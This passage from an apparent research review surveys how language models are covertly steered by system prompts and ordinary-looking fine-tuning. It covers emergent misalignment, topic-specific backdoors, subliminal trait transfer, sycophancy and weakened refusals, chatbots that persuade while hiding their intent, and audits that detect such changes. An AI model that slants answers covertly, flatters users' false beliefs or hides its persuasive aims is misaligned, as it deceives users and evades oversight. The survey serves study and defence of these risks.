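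Larger models were better at matching the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.46 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved. More detailed instructions also mainly helped models match the requested amount, and Chang and colleagues found severe side effects in every model they tested. Requests for unusual combinations of attributes were especially difficult. Llama 3.3 70B made larger errors when asked to make text harder to read but less formal than when asked to increase or decrease both difficulty and formality.

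Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one reduced the problem. Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404 with four attempts, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one. A company that runs a chat app could likewise generate several answers and show the user only the one that best fits a hidden style target.

The published results don't separate length from the other properties, so they can't show whether verbosity is easier to steer than formality. The best evidence on length alone is the 200-word instruction described earlier, which cut answers by nearly half. That instruction would probably work just as well in a system prompt, and few users would know that longer answers were available.

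### Honesty and refusal in ordinary conversations

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) distinguishes obedience, in which a model follows an instruction to argue for a position, from alignment, in which it shifts towards a belief that the user happens to mention. It treats a balanced discussion that takes neither side as a separate outcome. The difference between obedience and alignment matters for honesty because whoever writes the instruction knows that the model is arguing as instructed, while a user who mentions a belief may take the model's agreement as independent support.

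By that standard, the six models that answered as Democrats or Republicans were not very candid. They were asked for their own views, but their answers depended on who was asking. In a follow-up on 30 questions, Törnberg and Schimmel first asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker stated no identity, 87% for a progressive Democrat and 19% for a conservative Republican. This pattern fits an attempt to please, though a model's report about the asker doesn't prove what caused its answer.

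These are opinions, so a model can agree with the user without saying anything false. When users challenged Qwen3 4B's factual answers in the experiment on stubbornness described earlier, the unsteered model gave up only 6.1% of its correct ones. The models, questions and kinds of pressure differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap this large suggests that a user's views shift a model's opinions more easily than its factual answers.

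Hidden text can also make a model less biased. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how often a model's own values silently influence its answers. In one task, adding the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its chat app cut this bias by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Tests without a system prompt may therefore misrepresent the answers users get, even when nobody has tried to steer the model.

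The nearest evidence on refusal concerns the political content of requests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that engage fully with criticism of one side but refuse, or add caveats, when the target is on the other. Each response may be defensible on its own, and the slant appears only when someone compares responses to many matched requests, which a single user is unlikely to do. But this is a bias in the models' default behaviour, and it doesn't show how much a persona or a user's stated opinion would change refusals of the same request. Until someone measures that directly, we can't say whether ordinary text steers refusal more easily than it steers political stance.

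### Do questionnaires measure stance or sensitivity to wording?

Much of the evidence on politics comes from questionnaires, where a shift in the score might reflect the format of the question instead of a change in stance. On the Political Compass Test, a model that always picks the first option scores 4.36 on the social axis, which makes it look clearly authoritarian even if it ignores every proposition. Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and the answer keys and averaged the results, so that such habits cancel out. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model then scored exactly at chance with every persona, so its position near the centre was noise, not moderation. The 27B model scored up to 94%, which a preference for certain positions or letters can't explain.

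Rewording the prompt can still move a score, so a real shift should be clearly larger than the one rewording produces. Bernardelle and colleagues tried several paraphrases of their prompt. These moved Mistral 7B's average position by 1.57 points, slightly more than the left-libertarian label did (1.42 points, combining both axes), so rewording could explain that label's effect on that model. For Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases moved the position by 0.73 points and the right-authoritarian label moved it by 8.6, a nearly twelvefold difference that sensitivity to wording can't plausibly explain.

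Samway and colleagues compared model ratings with those of four people on 20 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed restrictions slightly more than the people did when it chose a number, but 0.60 points less when it wrote a paragraph, so the format alone changed its score by about 0.74 points. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to locate a model's default position, but much less of one for the steering result, because the average gap of 3.10 points between the two instructions was measured in written paragraphs.

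Even so, a large, real shift in answers to one questionnaire does not necessarily mean that a model's values have changed. When Debevc and colleagues had models with the same personas classify hate speech, the political persona had only a modest effect on their judgements. This is a weak test, because recognising hate speech may not depend much on a person's politics, but it provides no evidence that the persona changed the models' judgement in general.

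Telling Gemma 3 27B to answer as a moderate centrist softened its answers much more than it changed their political direction. With no persona, the model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 61% of economic questions. With the centrist persona, it did so on 21%. Yet the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%, and on social questions the libertarian share stayed at about 70%. A developer who adds such an instruction to make a model neutral may get milder answers that mostly lean the same way.

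## Fine-tuning on ordinary-looking data

Unlike a persona in a system prompt, a change in behaviour from fine-tuning leaves no instruction to find. The training examples could still reveal the change, but several recent studies produced large changes with examples that look harmless.

### How narrow examples teach a broad disposition

Like training a soft prompt, fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable. But fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, or a small set of additions to them, so it also changes answers to questions on subjects the examples don't cover.

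Suppose 200 training answers about economics all favour low taxes and light regulation. Training could make those answers more probable by teaching the model to favour markets on economic questions, to imitate a right-leaning economist, or to take right-wing positions on everything. The examples can't distinguish between these possibilities, since none of them is about prisons or the climate. Which of these the model learns depends on which change to the weights reduces the loss most easily.

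The broad disposition often seems to be the easier one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied models trained on narrowly harmful data. The models were able to learn the narrow task alone, but becoming harmful in general was a more stable and more efficient solution. To get models that gave bad advice only about medicine, the team added a penalty, which their shorter account, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes. In outline,

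total loss = loss on the medical examples + *λ* × change in the model's behaviour on other subjects.

The second term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their original values, and *λ* sets its weight. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term, so it doesn't penalize changes in the model's other behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona explanation

In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected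 set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers, it argued that AI should enslave humanity.

The leading explanation is that the training brings out a persona. A model learns from web text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A malicious character would write deliberately unsafe code, so training on such code strengthens that character, which then appears on other subjects too. Two papers support this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web text about villainous characters.

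Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training examples in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

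These results count against the idea that the whole model switches to one evil persona. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which training strengthens a persona mainly on prompts that resemble the training examples. Either way, an auditor who tests only topics unlike those in the training data is likely to underestimate the change.

Emergent misalignment is a poor tool for covert steering because users will notice a model that says AI should enslave humans, and a competent programmer could spot the security holes in the code used for training. Shifts in political stance are milder, and entirely legitimate data can cause them.

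### Economics lessons that change views on crime

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) on sets of 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs. For the main experiment, Claude Opus 4 wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 technical questions about economics. All three versions were in dry academic prose and avoided parties, politicians and culture-war subjects. On the question of the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital, while the left-leaning one stresses how concentrated wealth is.

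Another pair of datasets had 100 questions about musical taste, with a liking for country music representing the right and a liking for pop, indie and hip-hop representing the left. Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers also reviewed the answers to make sure they were factually defensible, except in one food-safety dataset whose answers were deliberately false.

They then questioned the fine-tuned models about subjects outside the training data. GPT-4.1 graded the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift on a question was

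Δ = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model.

If the original model's answers about prison sentences average 0.65 and the fine-tuned model's average 0.45, Δ is −0.20, a move to the right. Graham and colleagues call the effect ideological generalisation. Its breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift clearly differs from zero.

Fine-tuning on economics data also shifted answers about criminal justice, the environment, medicine and even holiday planning. Right-leaning data moved the average score by −0.19 and left-leaning data moved it by +0.17. Scores on a control set of neutral choices, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Judges from three other model families gave almost the same pattern of scores, so GPT-4.1's biases as a grader don't explain the result.

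More practical datasets had similar effects. Training on 62 business questions about topics such as bonds and pricing produced a shift about three-quarters as large as training on academic economics did. Training on 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, which attributed workplace problems to systemic causes, produced a leftward shift 90% as large as the left-leaning economics data did. A company could easily build either kind of dataset with no political aim.

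On 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, the original model's answers were slightly closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics data removed nearly all of that lean, and fine-tuning on right-coded music data reversed it. The one-sentence introduction from a "conservative Republican" in the previous section had a stronger effect than the economics data, moving most models' answers well past the midpoint between the parties, but the fine-tuning is much harder to trace.

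### Does training add anything that examples in a prompt don't?

Showing a model the training examples in its prompt might shift its behaviour as much as fine-tuning on them. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same style and values "across all topics". They repeated this with five different draws of examples. They call the gap between this baseline and the fine-tuned model "amplification".

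On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples moved the score almost as much in a prompt (−0.21) as they did after fine-tuning (−0.26). On other subjects, they moved it by only −0.08 to +0.07 in a prompt, while fine-tuning on them moved it by −0.13 to −0.32 for most subjects.

Amplification is much weaker with the left-leaning data. Examples in a prompt mostly moved other subjects by +0.13 to +0.19, compared with +0.17 to +0.25 from fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few left-leaning examples may be enough to make it express that lean more strongly, while a shift to the right has to overcome that lean. The prompt also contains only five examples, while the fine-tuning data contain 200, so some of the amplification may come from the amount of data instead of the change in weights.

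The difference between fine-tuning and prompting is larger when the training data are overtly political. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained three small models on material such as politicians' statements and party manifestos, aiming for five positions from the progressive left to the conservative right. Fine-tuning greatly improved the models' grasp of each position, and naming the ideology in the prompt added little. However, a developer who reads such data will see their purpose.

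### Why right-leaning data produced left-wing extremism too

Graham and colleagues also wrote two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme views, one for the far right and one for the far left. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic prose | 0.28 | 0.31 |
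| Right-leaning economics, chat-assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced economics, academic prose | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Balanced economics, chat-assistant tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic prose | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning economics, chat-assistant tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The right-leaning academic data made the model more extreme in both directions, slightly more so on the far-left prompts. The writing style probably caused this, because putting the same arguments in the tone of a chat assistant brought the far-left score down to 0.14, close to the original model's score, and left the far-right score unchanged. An ideological persona can't easily explain the increase in both directions. The academic training answers present a confident technical argument and nothing else. A model that has learned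 to do this may also write a confident argument for violent revolution when a prompt asks for one, where the original model would have objected or added caveats.

The balanced data fit this reading, since they too raised the far-left score more in academic prose than in the assistant's tone. But the right-coded music answers raised the far-left score to 0.30 even though the music answers are short and chatty. They are also blunt ("Country every time"), so the two kinds of data may share a lack of hedging.

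The table also weakens the headline result for economics. Balanced academic answers and right-leaning ones both raised the far-right score to 0.28, so the slant of the data can't explain the rise. Similarly, the original model scored −8.38 on economics in the Political Compass Test, and right-leaning data moved it to −4.00 and balanced data to −3.50. A developer who balances a dataset may still shift a left-leaning model to the right.

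The effect of the music data is clearer, because the model trained on the right-coded version scored far above the one trained on the left-coded version on the far-right prompts. Some of the right-coded model's answers were openly antisemitic, so it would fail any audit that covered such subjects. An audit of ability alone would not detect the change, since accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's for every dataset except the deliberately false one, where it fell by 16.2 points.

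### How far the political result carries over

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiments on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and got smaller shifts of −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics. The leftward shift is convincing, but there is no sign that the right-leaning slant itself had any effect on Gemma, because balanced economics moved the model by −0.06 and accurate answers about food safety moved it by −0.03.

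The effect also occurs with text written by people rather than by another language model. Fine-tuning on questions and answers from the websites of right-leaning think tanks moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07, and using those from left-leaning ones moved it by +0.11. These texts were openly about policy, and some covered the same subjects as the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how far the effect spreads beyond the training topics.

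Mixing in an equal number of everyday questions and answers weakened the effect, but unevenly. The right-leaning economics data then clearly shifted only 2 of 10 subject areas, compared with all 10 for the left-leaning data, at about half the original strength. Again, it seems easier to push a model further in the direction it already leans.

### Slanting the tone on a single topic

Someone who wants to stay hidden may prefer a shift that appears on one topic and nowhere else. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to show such a shift. After training on data in which 1% of the examples were slanted, a model answered questions on the chosen topic as if they came with a hidden instruction to be more negative or more positive. The model was Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model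 now only of historical interest. The table shows the percentage of answers with the intended tone. A separate model was trained for each topic and direction.

| Topic | Negative, before | Negative, after | Positive, before | Positive, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 93.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 97.0 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 32.0 | 35.5 | 73.0 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target for negative steering because it was fairly new and the model had been trained on little text about it. Abortion was the hardest, perhaps because people have argued about it at length for decades.

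The positive results don't fit this well. Abortion gained 37.5 points, more than either of the other topics. That was 58% of the possible gain, about the same as for Biden (60%) and less than for OpenAI (83%). A stronger OpenAI model that was openly instructed to take the negative slant also reached only 44%, 76.5% and 34% on the three topics. The order is therefore not specific to fine-tuning, and it may reflect how many questions on each topic leave room for criticism. A request for a list of a politician's achievements, for example, leaves little.

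The slant was largely confined to the target topic. Scores for general instructions and the tone on comparable topics hardly changed. For negative answers about Biden, an AI judge's quality score dropped from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, but Yan and colleagues found the bias hard for people to identify without checking outside sources. A developer had a better chance of catching it, since an automated quality check on the training data usually removed most of the slanted examples.

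### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A quality check can work only if something is wrong with the examples. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with some trait generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student tended to acquire the trait, even when the trait was misalignment and the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

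Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a geometric explanation. Treat all of a model's weights as one long vector. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait moved its weights a distance *ε* in the direction *t*, a vector of length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student's weights by *s*, and its squared distance from the teacher changes by

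|*s*|² − 2*ε*(*s* · *t*).

The last term inside the brackets is positive if the student moves even partly in the direction *t*. Take *ε* = 1 and a small step of length 0.2, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to *t*. The squared distance to the teacher changes by 0.04 − 0.2 = −0.16, so the student ends up closer to the teacher. Copying the teacher's numbers, whatever they mean, tends to require such a step, and the student picks up the trait as a result.

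Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal. A fresh copy of the model trained on the rest was more likely to name that animal as its favourite than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told to love it.

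| Animal | Gain from unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Gain from sentences critical of the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | – |

In the last column, a teacher model with a strong preference for dolphins faithfully paraphrased sentences describing dolphins as vicious or ugly, and the student still came to prefer dolphins. A person reading this training set would predict the opposite. But preferences shifted substantially for only two of the five animals, so someone trying this with a trait of their own choosing couldn't count on success.

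The effect is also usually weak, though possible, when the student and teacher are different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of very small models. When student and teacher came from the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from Pythia models with different starting weights and training data order, 19% of runs did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

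Tang and colleagues also found that the signal is sometimes fairly crude. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number appeared, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family. For the Pythia models, an auditor with data from an unbiased version of the teacher could in principle detect the difference by counting the numbers.

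Nearly all of these experiments concern favourite animals. Hatami and colleagues also tested preferences for facial features such as beards, and found that a student's wording can come to resemble its teacher's. A liking for dolphins is probably easier to instil than a change in honesty or refusal, because developers train models at length on those behaviours. But misalignment has also been transferred through numbers, which suggests that more serious traits can pass in the same way. Few experiments have tested how easily political stance transfers compared with tone or persona.

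### Warmth, agreement and false claims

Training for a pleasant style can make a model less honest. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer answers. The warm models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. They promoted conspiracy theories, gave wrong medical advice and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would miss these problems.

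Graham and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. On prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as stopping a necessary medicine, the model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on the same facts in a scientific tone raised it to 0.82. Tone can't be the whole explanation, because training on the right-leaning business answers lowered the score further, to 0.51.

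Sycophancy can also enter through preference training, a kind of fine-tuning in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, yet the paper found no examples of the behaviour in the data. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn, and in the 11 of these where the user corrected a fact, the correction was reasonable.

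The cause was which models had written the answers. A common form of preference training scores an answer *y* by how much more probable training has made it:

score(*y*) = *β* × ln(new probability of *y* / old probability of *y*)

Here *β* is a constant, and training pushes the score of each preferred answer above that of the rejected one. In about half of OLMo's data, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. The large model is 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in to users, and OLMo picked up this tendency by learning to sound more like the large model and less like the tiny one.

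Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones. Training on that half of the data alone gave a rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped ones. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers caused less than half the increase, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters more than the preferred answers themselves. Filtering out up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 examples had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

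This doesn't happen in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang and Zehr, 2026) followed three open models through training and found that preference training increased sycophancy in only 4 of 9 cases, by an average of 4.2 points, because most of the sycophancy was already there before it. The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on who wrote the answers. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly in another model, whose data came from a mixed pool of writers, but more than doubled when they retrained that model with the Qwen pair.

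### Refusals weaken without harmful examples

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three open models answered harmful requests considerably more often after training on a general set of everyday instructions.

The style of the training examples affects which refusals weaken. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks in a fixed style, such as lists or poems. The model's refusals weakened most for harmful requests in the same style. They suggest that the model learns to associate the style with harmless requests. A small amount of safety training in the matching style prevented this weakening in three models, which still learned the style.

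This kind of shift is easy to cause by accident and hard to notice. Customers with ordinary questions never come across it, and the developer sees a model that does its new job well. A safety test might also miss part of it if the test requests aren't written in the style of the training data.

### Answer length follows the examples

Length seems to move readily under fine-tuning, in both directions. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's answers to trivia questions averaged 7.1 tokens. Showing it examples of short answers in the prompt reduced this to 5.9, and three light forms of fine-tuning reduced it to between 4.7 and 5.0. Fine-tuning therefore cut length by about a third at most, similar to the limit for steering vectors, but these answers were already short. It also made the lengths much more uniform, which the examples in the prompt did not.

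Longer examples have the opposite effect. *$\pi^2$* (2026) studied training on worked reasoning with a median length of 1,480 tokens. One open model's answers became substantially longer, and another model's answers came to match the length distribution of the larger model that had supplied the examples.

Such a change would hardly stand out, because answers are already getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that average output length grows about 2.2-fold a year for models that answer directly and fivefold for models that reason step by step first. It also notes that much of the apparent improvement from training chat models on human preferences comes from longer answers rather than better content.

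None of these studies tests how much padding fine-tuning can add to ordinary chat answers before users object. The closest is *Controlled Diversity* (Schenke and Baumann, 2025), which trained models to meet explicit length requirements and largely succeeded. Training on examples from a different model could also change the quality of the answers. Using the model's own answers as examples removed that side effect, so an auditor would find little besides the change in length.

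## Who notices: users, auditors and the model itself

Whether anyone notices a change in a model's behaviour depends on more than the size of the change. Researchers have measured detection separately for chatbot users, auditors and the models themselves.

### Users miss most hidden persuasion

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, everyone said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

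| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

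Detection accuracy measures both whether people noticed the steering and whether they identified its target. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the chatbot persuaded without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. The product of these two figures is the 17.9% in the table. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% noticed bias.

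Even that 14.6% is probably mostly background suspicion, since by the same arithmetic 10% to 12% of people reported bias in the two conditions with no persuasion. Hiding the intent therefore reduced suspicion to within a few points of what an ordinary ranked list arouses.

The 35.1% looks low for people who had labels on their screens. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. If so, the question measured whether people felt steered, and the labels did little to make them feel that way. The labels also didn't significantly reduce the share who chose a sponsored book.

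Chatbots that hid their intent kept only about 40% of the effect of persuasion, measured against the chatbot with neutral descriptions. They cut the extra length of sponsored descriptions from 67 words to 29 and mostly stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions, but they still often added caveats about those books. Such caveats were a better predictor of users choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. This is only a correlation, because the models chose when to add caveats, but it suggests that a covert operator can gain more by sounding less enthusiastic about the alternatives than by sounding more enthusiastic about the target.

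People reported political slant more often in an older experiment. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure policies and a city budget with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Of the people given a slanted chatbot, 54% said it was likely or definitely biased.

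This doesn't show that politics is easier to spot than sales talk. The partisan chatbots weren't told to be subtle, and the analysis counted only the people who missed the bias, not those who would call a neutral chatbot biased. The slant also lay in what the chatbots emphasised. The conservative one talked about public safety and veterans and the liberal one about fairness, but both used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one.

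People who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

### An argument can go unnoticed and still fail

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers gave some of the chatbots a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

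Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. One openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant, but the effect on the full three-question scale just reached significance.

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never came across the hidden argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Rarity doesn't fully explain the argument's weak effect, because even among people who received it, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden version was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with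 212 in the open one.

Users rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on bias, compared with 1.55 and 1.28 for the open conversation. No single user could be sure of a shift of about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but a survey of thousands can detect it. Users were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

The ratio of the change in opinion to the change in perceived persuasion was 0.27 for the hidden argument and 0.23 for the open one. The estimates are too rough to distinguish these ratios, so there is no evidence here that hiding the argument shifted opinion more for the same change in perceived persuasion.

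But covert persuasion clearly worked in the bookshop. This was probably because shoppers had asked for a recommendation, so there was a chance to persuade them in every conversation, and because few people hold firm views about a novel they haven't read. In a side experiment that supports this, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. A similar instruction, to present social media favourably, moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 standard deviations three weeks later. A covert slant therefore probably works best on subjects that users raise themselves.

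### Auditors can detect a change without asking about it

Anything that persuades a user has to appear in the answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them can look for it. *Don't Change My View* does this by comparing answers collected at two different times, without asking the model about its bias. The auditor asks the model a few general questions many times, saves the answers and repeats the process later. A text-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts each answer into a vector. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity between the two averages.

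Answers vary from one run to the next, so the similarity is never exactly 1. To find out how low it can fall by chance, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates the similarity. After many such shuffles,

*p* = shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower / all shuffles.

If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity that low, *p* is 0.003, and random variation is an unlikely explanation. The method raises an alarm when *p* is below 0.05.

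One test used the subtle system prompts described earlier, which cast the model as a believer in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The auditor asked only about politics in general. Other tests gave models religious views or added a conservative Christian outlook to the long system prompt of Grok 4, a 2025 chatbot. Across all four models tested, the method missed 10 of 454 changes (2.2%) and raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons where nothing had changed (2.6%). Its perfect score on Grok 4 comes from a single altered prompt, so it is limited evidence of how well the method works on other prompts.

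These error rates are excellent for detecting a change, but a change isn't necessarily a bias. The test can flag even typing errors in a system prompt, so it would probably also flag a warmer tone or longer answers. The auditor also needs answers from before the steering began, so a model that was slanted from the start would pass. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor who checks an unchanged model every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The experiments covered only changes to system prompts, so the error rates may not hold for fine-tuning.

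### Recovering hidden instructions from activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can try to recover the hidden instruction. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to do this for Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model. The interpreter takes the activations at one layer for the last 128 tokens of an answer, converts them into input vectors and feeds them back into the same model like a soft prompt. With small trained additions to its weights, the model then lists the instructions it was following, or at least had received, when it wrote the answer.

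Training began with examples of correct lists. In a further stage, an AI judge rewarded lists for high coverage and penalised unsupported items:

coverage = instructions recovered / instructions given

unsupported rate = listed items with no basis / all listed items

If a model received five instructions and the interpreter lists four items, three of them right and one invented, coverage is 60% and the unsupported rate is 25%. The table compares PRISM's coverage with GPT-5.5's, which had only the text of the answer. The last two rows count only the covert instructions, except in the final column, which covers the whole list.

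| What the monitor had to recover | PRISM | GPT-5.5, text only | PRISM's unsupported items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary requests | 97.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| Instructions about role, style, format and topic | 76.1% | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Hidden objectives in the system's instructions | 84.4% | 55.6% | 0.8% |
| Instructions planted in a document or web page | 67.6% | 53.6% | 4.8% |

GPT-5.5 recovered more than half of the hidden objectives from the answers alone, so a reader looking for instructions can see much of what users miss. Activations help most with role and style, where a single answer may not show whether the model was instructed to answer that way or did so by chance.

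PRISM still missed about a third of the planted instructions. Gressel and colleagues had selected test cases in which the model followed the covert instruction. In separate tests, PRISM recovered many instructions that the model had refused to follow, so finding an instruction doesn't prove that it changed the answer. When the researchers prevented the answer's tokens from drawing on the prompt while recording the activations, average coverage fell from 76.7% to 53.8%. These experiments don't test whether PRISM would detect a bias from fine-tuning, where the prompt contains no instruction to recover.

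### Can a model tell that somebody is steering it?

Activation steering leaves no instruction either, but the model's later layers process the added vector and could in principle respond to it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this in *Steering Awareness* by adding vectors for concepts such as "London" to one token's activation, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

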